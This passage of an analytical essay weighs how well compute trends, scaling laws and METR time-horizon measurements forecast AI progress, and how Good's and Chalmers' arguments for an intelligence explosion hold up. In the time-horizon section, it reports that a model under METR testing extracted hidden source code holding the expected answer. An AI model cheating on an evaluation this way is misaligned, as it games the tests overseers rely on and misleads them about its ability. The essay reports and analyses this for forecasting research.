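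Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49% and 94% of the improvement to computing power, depending on the field, and 88% in chess. The chess figure is probably too high, because software and hardware improved together and they credit computing power with some of the gains from software. They themselves mention that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC.

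Deep Blue's engineers provide a way to correct for this. They expected to gain 200 Elo points by making their machine ten times faster, an estimate that excludes software improvements. Each year, chess programs used about 38% more compute and gained 37.6 points. At 200 points per tenfold increase, the added compute still explains 28 of those points, or about three-quarters.

### How fast does the software improve?

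Researchers usually measure software progress in language models by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. They call this algorithmic efficiency, though the measure often includes gains from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated a threefold improvement per year. Epoch AI compares this with a later estimate by Ho's group, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher, all based on released models.

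| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho's group, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's own best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Over five years, threefold yearly gains compound to a factor of about 240, and tenfold yearly gains to a factor of 100,000. A forecaster would therefore still be very uncertain about effective compute even if they knew exactly how hardware would improve.

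The estimates are so rough because developers publish little about their training runs, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to compare models released many years apart. Some of the statistical assumptions are also doubtful. Ho's first model assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Agreement between estimates is not very reassuring either, since they may measure different things. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that of three figures of about three- or fourfold a year, two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

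Experiments avoid some of these problems. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate figures.

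Patel and Han used small models, and careful data selection may matter less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from worse text. Much research on model design has also aimed to keep very large training runs from failing, and the benefit of that work hardly shows in a small experiment.

### When better algorithms need more compute

A forecaster who multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on small models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Together, the changes they tested gave less than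 a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test.

They then looked for the rest at larger scales by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network that processes text in sequence. Loss followed a power law for both, but it fell more steeply for the transformer. If the new design's exponent is, say, a quarter larger than the old one's, its advantage grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. A company with a data centre would therefore gain far more from the same invention than a student with one graphics card, who would gain little.

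Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two changes, which help more at larger scales, account for 88% of the gain measured in logarithms. If this is right, much of the apparent steady stream of inventions was really developers buying more chips, which increased the gains from two old inventions.

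Gundlach's finding may be wrong. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Ho and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in the published record and found the effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's finding as conclusive, which seems premature, but it raises the good question of whether researchers found algorithms that suit large scales because they were working with ever more compute. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked harder for ideas that work with little compute.

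The finding also makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute used for language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Gundlach's 3,360-fold gain in efficiency adds another 3.5, so compute's direct share is about two-thirds. But Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that the same inventions would have brought only a 20-fold gain, or 1.3 orders, at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If we credit the rest of the efficiency gain to compute, because it depended on greater scale, compute's share rises to nearly nine-tenths. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the rest of the gain required both inventions and more compute, so it can be credited to either.

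Growth rates have a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same extra improvement, which doubles their efficiency at every scale. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% figure will predict rapid algorithmic progress even though no new algorithms are being invented.

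### More ability from less training compute

Ability can also rise without an increase in training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. The comparison may understate the compute behind the newer model, because when a developer uses a large model to produce training material for a small one, the usual accounting leaves out the large model's compute.

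The same thing has happened with frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year, but GPT-5 was the more capable model.

This doesn't refute Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws, which describe only what happens when a developer adds compute to a fixed recipe during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But the laws cover a shrinking part of what makes new models better. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Developers also let models reason for longer before answering. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs much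 more.

### A threshold that nobody has measured

Scaling laws are a good answer to the claim that no relation between computing power and ability is known. Researchers varied compute while holding the training recipe fixed, made predictions in advance for larger models, and were often right. Critics now need a more specific objection, because the relation is known for prediction error, known reasonably well for many test scores over short extrapolations, and known poorly for useful work.

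The most important gap in the hardware argument is that no scaling law shows how low a model's loss must fall before the model can take over AI research. A forecaster has to know this to predict when an intelligence explosion would happen. Losses are also hard to compare across studies, because they depend on the text used and on how researchers divide it into tokens.

An error in this threshold also shifts a forecast more than the same percentage error in the brain's computing power. Suppose one forecaster thinks that research ability arrives at a loss of 1.85 on Hoffmann's scale and another thinks 1.80. These estimates differ by less than 3%. But the reducible part of the loss is 0.16 for the first and 0.11 for the second, and going from the first to the second takes about 11 times the compute. At the recent growth rate of training runs, that increase would take two years. If budgets stopped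 growing and developers relied only on chips that double in speed every two years, it would take about seven.

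## Can measured ability be extrapolated instead of hardware?

A forecaster who doesn't know how computing power turns into ability can leave out hardware, plot the measured ability of AI systems against time, and extrapolate that trend. Better algorithms, better data and bigger budgets all raise the curve, and the forecaster doesn't have to separate their effects.

The method needs a scale that covers both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and today's models. METR uses the length of the tasks a system can complete, which has no upper limit. Exam scores would not work because they stop at 100%.

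### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

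Each AI system then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

and finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

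The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The starting year changes the forecast

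METR's doubling time depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. The table uses the January measurements. Its last column shows when models would reach 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. That is five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR put at 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
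| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the slope. The long window averages over years in which developers built AI quite differently. Choosing between them requires judging what sped progress up in 2024 and whether it will last, which the curve alone doesn't show.

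Some of the speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, but METR had kept the oldest models' old scores instead of rerunning them.

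One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), considers the long-run slope more important than any single model's score. He still holds that horizons double every six to seven months, a trend the original paper extrapolated to month-long tasks in 2030. But he reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, the trend's first test on new models. A seven-month doubling time would have given only about 2.4-fold growth.

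### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026, METR published a result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It had already called the task collection "nearly saturated" in a February progress report (METR, 2026). If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

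In March, METR (2026) tested how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this change could only improve the model's results. The formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated horizon.

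The human times are uncertain too. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR found that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times will therefore include many overestimates. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

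These errors have little effect on predicted dates, for the same reason that a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling, which delays a predicted date by three months if horizons double every four months. The errors have more effect on the estimated doubling time, because they mainly affect the newest models. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons doubled about six times between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Opus 4.5. If the long tasks take half as long as listed, horizons doubled only five times and the doubling time becomes 107 days.

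Cheating caused a much bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. This could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. Dropping those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

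### Half the time or four-fifths of the time

A system that fails half the time is no use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, as METR has found so far, requiring 80% reliability delays every predicted date by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if each doubling takes four months. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because doing so would take about 300 varied tasks of each length.

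On real work, the two may not grow at the same rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian outlet ixbt.com, reports figures OpenAI has published on how often its coding agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

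METR's formula turns these into rough horizons if we assume that every task in a band has the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours, on a logarithmic scale). On that assumption, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data.

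In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used fuller data and reached a similar figure. He puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based charts predict.

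Part of this gap exists because the people METR timed were new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. Naam cites estimates that this can make a difference of up to tenfold. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the 80% horizon, and METR's fast growth at 50% could also be real. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks became harder, the success rates understate the progress.

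### Has growth already begun to slow?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a levelling-off at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, after which the curve still rises, but more and more slowly.

They don't give a figure for the ceiling, but METR's original measurements allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve's inflection point was at about 100 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so horizons should have stopped growing at about 200 minutes.

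Measured horizons have since passed the ceiling in Ge and colleagues' preprint, which is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is still around 12 hours after METR corrected its fitting method in March. Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more. The comparison mixes METR's old and new tasks, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as the new tasks raised GPT-5's score, would bring it to only about five hours.

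The curve turned so early partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithms of those minutes. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% then counts as much as overestimating GPT-4's five minutes fourfold. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and over so short a period an exponential, a straight line and an S-curve look much alike. The S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but METR hadn't tried to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

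Their second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It multiplies the ability of a basic language model by a boost from reasoning, which developers added from late 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the fit puts the inflection points at November 2024 for the basic part and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, the projection stays close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months and would have reached roughly five hours by then. Both curves were too low, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had passed that level months earlier.

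Ge and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that the product of many S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, slows each time one of the curves levels off, and stops growing soon after the last one turns. METR's doubling times got shorter instead, so a new S-curve must have been added, and reasoning is a plausible candidate. Ge and colleagues could still be right that growth will stop unless more breakthroughs arrive. But their conclusion doesn't include a date, because nobody can predict the next breakthrough from the curve.

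### Growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters think that an exponential is too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over coding and then AI research, leading to an intelligence explosion. One of the models behind its dates extended METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes time T, all future doublings together take

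T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

With T at four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, regardless of its starting length. A system that can do one-second tasks and one that can do one-hour tasks would reach that point at the same time.

The blogger titotal criticised the model in June 2025, partly for this insensitivity to the starting horizon. titotal also objected that the forecasters had given little justification for the accelerating curve and that it fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still expected acceleration. The main argument for acceleration is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long the task takes, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would eventually have to grow faster than exponentially.

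METR's author calls this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. In the later AI Futures model, by the same group of forecasters, a single parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An infinite horizon also isn't needed in practice. An exponential trend that doubles a 16-hour horizon every four months would pass 30 years of full-time work in four years, after twelve doublings.

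The early evidence on *AI 2027* was mixed. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating line, on which the horizon would reach four hours by the end of that year. On Naam's version of METR's chart, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted.

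Later assessments of *AI 2027* differ depending on which quantity they examine, so a single score for the scenario would hide a large disagreement. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by more than a hundredfold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at how much AI speeds up AI research and finds that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential forecasting models and compare their predictions with what happens.

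METR compared how well an exponential and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date, fit the results for models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. The shorter doubling times since then suggest acceleration, but a single switch to a faster exponential in 2024 fits them about as well as ongoing acceleration does.

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a general test for faster-than-exponential growth, which looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration of ability is increasing. The test is too easy to pass, because ordinary exponential growth, e^(kt) with k > 0, has the third derivative k³e^(kt), which is always positive. The third derivative of t³ is also positive, though t³ grows more slowly than any growing exponential. A better sign of faster-than-exponential growth is a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and Orban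 notes that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee this. He tried his detector only on simulated data, where it raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases.

### From longer tasks to a feedback loop

If the trend continues, AI systems will complete longer tasks of the kind METR sets. Those tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most month-long projects require people to work together. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A METR author points out that a system might need help half as often, but with harder problems each time.

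Ability also varies widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and visual computer use, and found similar exponential growth. But horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a lag of three to four years if horizons double every seven months.

AI research needs good judgement as well as good code. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, so a curve built from such tasks may rise faster than the ability to choose what to research. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model on a tight budget and a set of conceptual arguments. METR's larger update two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*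 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

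To detect a feedback loop, a forecaster has to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to do this using the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

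This is more direct evidence of a loop than any time horizon, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself raised two further problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, and relies on the unreleased models to rule that out.

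Even if AI doubled the pace of research, that could be a one-off gain. Progress would then follow a steeper straight line on a logarithmic plot, with a constant doubling time. In a self-reinforcing loop, each generation of systems speeds up research by more than the last. METR thinks AI's contribution rose over the year, as it would early in such a loop. But Moravec's mixed case, in which computers gradually join human researchers, stays very close to an ordinary exponential until shortly before it explodes. To distinguish a loop from a one-off gain, METR would have to repeat its measurement on several generations of models and separate the effect of AI from that of spending each time.

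## Does the objection touch arguments that do not extrapolate?

The causal objection to hardware forecasts is that nobody knows how ability depends on computing power, so a forecaster can't use a trend in computing power to predict when machines will reach a given level of ability. Some critics also take the weakness of the trend as a reason to doubt superintelligence itself. That follows only if the case for superintelligence depends on the trend, and several of its best-known defenders had already stopped relying on it.

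The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of an intelligence explosion, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and didn't claim to know when an explosion would happen. Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, called Moore's law a "red herring" in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon write in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that they "will not assume the continuation of Moore's law". They also don't assume that software improves in step with hardware or that AI progress is speeding up.

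An argument that does not extrapolate can still depend on claims about causes. If it has a premise about how hard intelligence is to build or how quickly it improves, a critic can ask what supports that premise, just as critics asked Kurzweil what connects hardware growth to intelligence.

### Good's argument without his date

Good's first step is that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines. This follows from his definition, so no discovery about chips or brains could refute it.

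His next step, that the machine could design even better machines, is not part of the definition. A machine could be the best designer and still fail to improve on itself if better designs were hard enough to find. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites programs so that they run faster. When it is run on its own code, it speeds itself up once and then stops improving. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

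Thousands of engineers work on a modern processor, and a machine that outperforms each of them separately might not outperform all of them together. Bostrom answers in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that AI programs cost very little to copy, so a great many human-level AIs could exist shortly after the first. How many depends on how much computing power each copy needs, which is a fact about hardware but not about its growth trend.

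Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes the AI of the 2020s well. But his argument doesn't support his prediction that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, so the causal objection applies to that prediction. Less obviously, the objection also applies to the step from one better machine to many, because that step depends on what limits design, and Good had no evidence about those limits.

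### Chalmers' premises

Chalmers restructured the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He argues that human-level AI will arrive before long, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

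Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

He supports the main premises with more detailed ones, which are not all of the same kind.

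| Premise | Kind of claim | Does the causal objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine, made of parts that obey laws | Empirical | No |
| People will be able to emulate it within centuries | Empirical, with a date | To the date |
| A working emulation would count as human-level AI | Conceptual | No |
| Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight | Empirical | No |
| People can match evolution's result, and much faster | Empirical, with a date | To the date |
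| The method that first gives human-level AI will be easy to improve | Empirical | Partly |
| More intelligent systems are proportionately better at creating intelligent systems | Empirical | Yes |
| Each step after human-level AI takes decades at most | Timing | Yes |

### What brains and evolution prove

A human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence. We can know that such an object can exist without knowing how it works, so the causal objection does not apply to this argument.

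People who deny that a machine could match the brain need a different objection. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that it works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that both describe a mechanism, which engineers could build into an artificial system. John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system that perfectly copied someone's behaviour might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acts superintelligently will change the world whether or not it is conscious. A critic could still hold that something nonphysical steers the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness.

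Minds far above the human level are a harder case, because nobody has observed one. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. More concretely, MIRI's (formerly the Singularity Institute's) *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that people who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task, and that machines can surpass us in both. Even a machine no cleverer than a good scientist would be formidable if thousands of copies ran at many times human speed. These arguments are decent evidence that superintelligence is possible, and none of them depends on a trend.

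Chalmers relies partly on evolution to get from possibility to a date. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without planning, so people who can plan should be able to do it much faster. But we don't know how lucky evolution was. If intelligent life appeared on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as they would if it were easy. The researcher Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this problem in a reply to Chalmers. Because of it, our own existence is poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

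Octopuses are better evidence, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, and we could have been here to ask the question even if they hadn't. Chalmers accepted that point but still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in 2012. The luck problem weakens the estimate of how much work intelligence takes, and therefore any date based on it, but it doesn't weaken the claim that intelligence is possible.

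Chalmers' dates come from judgement more than from his premises. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He did not extrapolate from hardware growth, so he avoided the errors of that method, but he gave no other calculation for either estimate.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Chalmers relied most on his other route to human-level AI, brain emulation, which he defines as simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. In the usual proposal, a team would preserve a brain, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices under powerful microscopes. Software would then trace every neuron and connection through the images. The team would assign each neuron equations for its electrical behaviour, run them all together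 on a computer, and connect the result to a robot or simulated body.

None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Similarly, someone writing an emulator for an old games console has to know how its processor carries out each instruction, but not how to play the games. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain emulation requires an understanding of the brain's basic components, but not of how cognition works.

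The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that researchers could first emulate a brain by brute force, then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite unlike human thought. He was right about machine learning, at least for a wide range of abilities.

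Emulation needs a good theory of neurons. A programmer emulating a games console has a manual for its processor, but neuroscientists don't have one for the brain. This is why the wiring map of the 302-neuron worm wasn't enough to simulate all of the worm's behavior.

The computing power required also depends heavily on the missing theory. In their 2008 roadmap for emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if a fairly simple model of firing neurons were enough, about 10²² if the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron mattered, and about 10⁴³ if the simulation had to follow individual molecules. With an 18-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 125 years of hardware growth. Few neuroscientists expect emulation to require molecular detail, but even the first two figures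 are 20 years apart.

Some recent evidence supports the low end. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from a wiring map of the fruit fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical rule and used the map to set which neurons excite or inhibit which others. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly feed. This is impressive for a model with so little detail, but the researchers tested only a few circuits for feeding and grooming, and the simulated fly can't learn because its connection strengths never change.

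Working without a theory also makes mistakes hard to find. If an emulated brain produces only noise, the team has to work out which of billions of settings is wrong, which requires some idea of what the brain should be doing. They could compare the simulation with recordings from living brains, or start with small animals and work up. Both would help, but both would also teach the team a good deal of theory.

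Other critics question whether intelligence can develop without a body. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, thinks that intelligence depends on interaction with a rich environment, which a brain in a computer would lack. Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate the environment too, though this would take more computing power. Bostrom had pointed out years earlier that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities still develop normal minds, so limited interaction with the world seems to be enough. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't need a full human body, though even those people grow up among other people.

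The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers allowed up to a century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century to capture any remaining inner structure of the cells and the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation might be possible within decades. The emulation argument gives no reason to expect thirty years rather than three hundred, so a critic can accept all its premises about the brain and still reject a predicted date.

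Emulation is also the route where a hardware trend is most useful. If neuroscientists knew how much detail to simulate and could scan a whole brain, a forecaster could reasonably use the trend to estimate when computers would be able to run the simulation. Bostrom used the brain's processing power in roughly this way. When the commentator Ellen Jenkins accused him of treating calculations per second as a measure of intelligence, Bostrom replied that he was only estimating the hardware needed to replicate human cognition, and that intelligence also depends on software.

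### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers needs an "extendible method" to get beyond human level, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate emulation is more like the original person but no more intelligent. Chalmers expected emulated researchers on fast computers to help find another method, but the explosion would then depend on that method and on the speed of the hardware.

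A learning algorithm is more promising, because developers can improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers expected this to happen soon because new computing products always become obsolete quickly. This extrapolation from the history of computers has the usual weakness that those products were not human-level AIs. The premise has better support now. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players and kept improving, and the scaling laws for language models show no sign of a barrier at human ability. Neither result proves that AI research will go the same way.

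The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead start at 10% and halve with each generation, the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

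The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains of this kind approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain for every generation. He is right as a point of logic, but the argument applies to real machines only if each generation would achieve that minimum.

Chalmers' evidence is that small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing relied on the work of many mathematicians and engineers, and he didn't make his successors any more intelligent. MIRI argues that the returns are much higher for computers than for people, because a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the improvement in itself and restart, whereas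 someone who discovers how to build a better neuron can't use it. That explains why a self-improvement loop could exist, but not how strong it would be. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the returns are weak.

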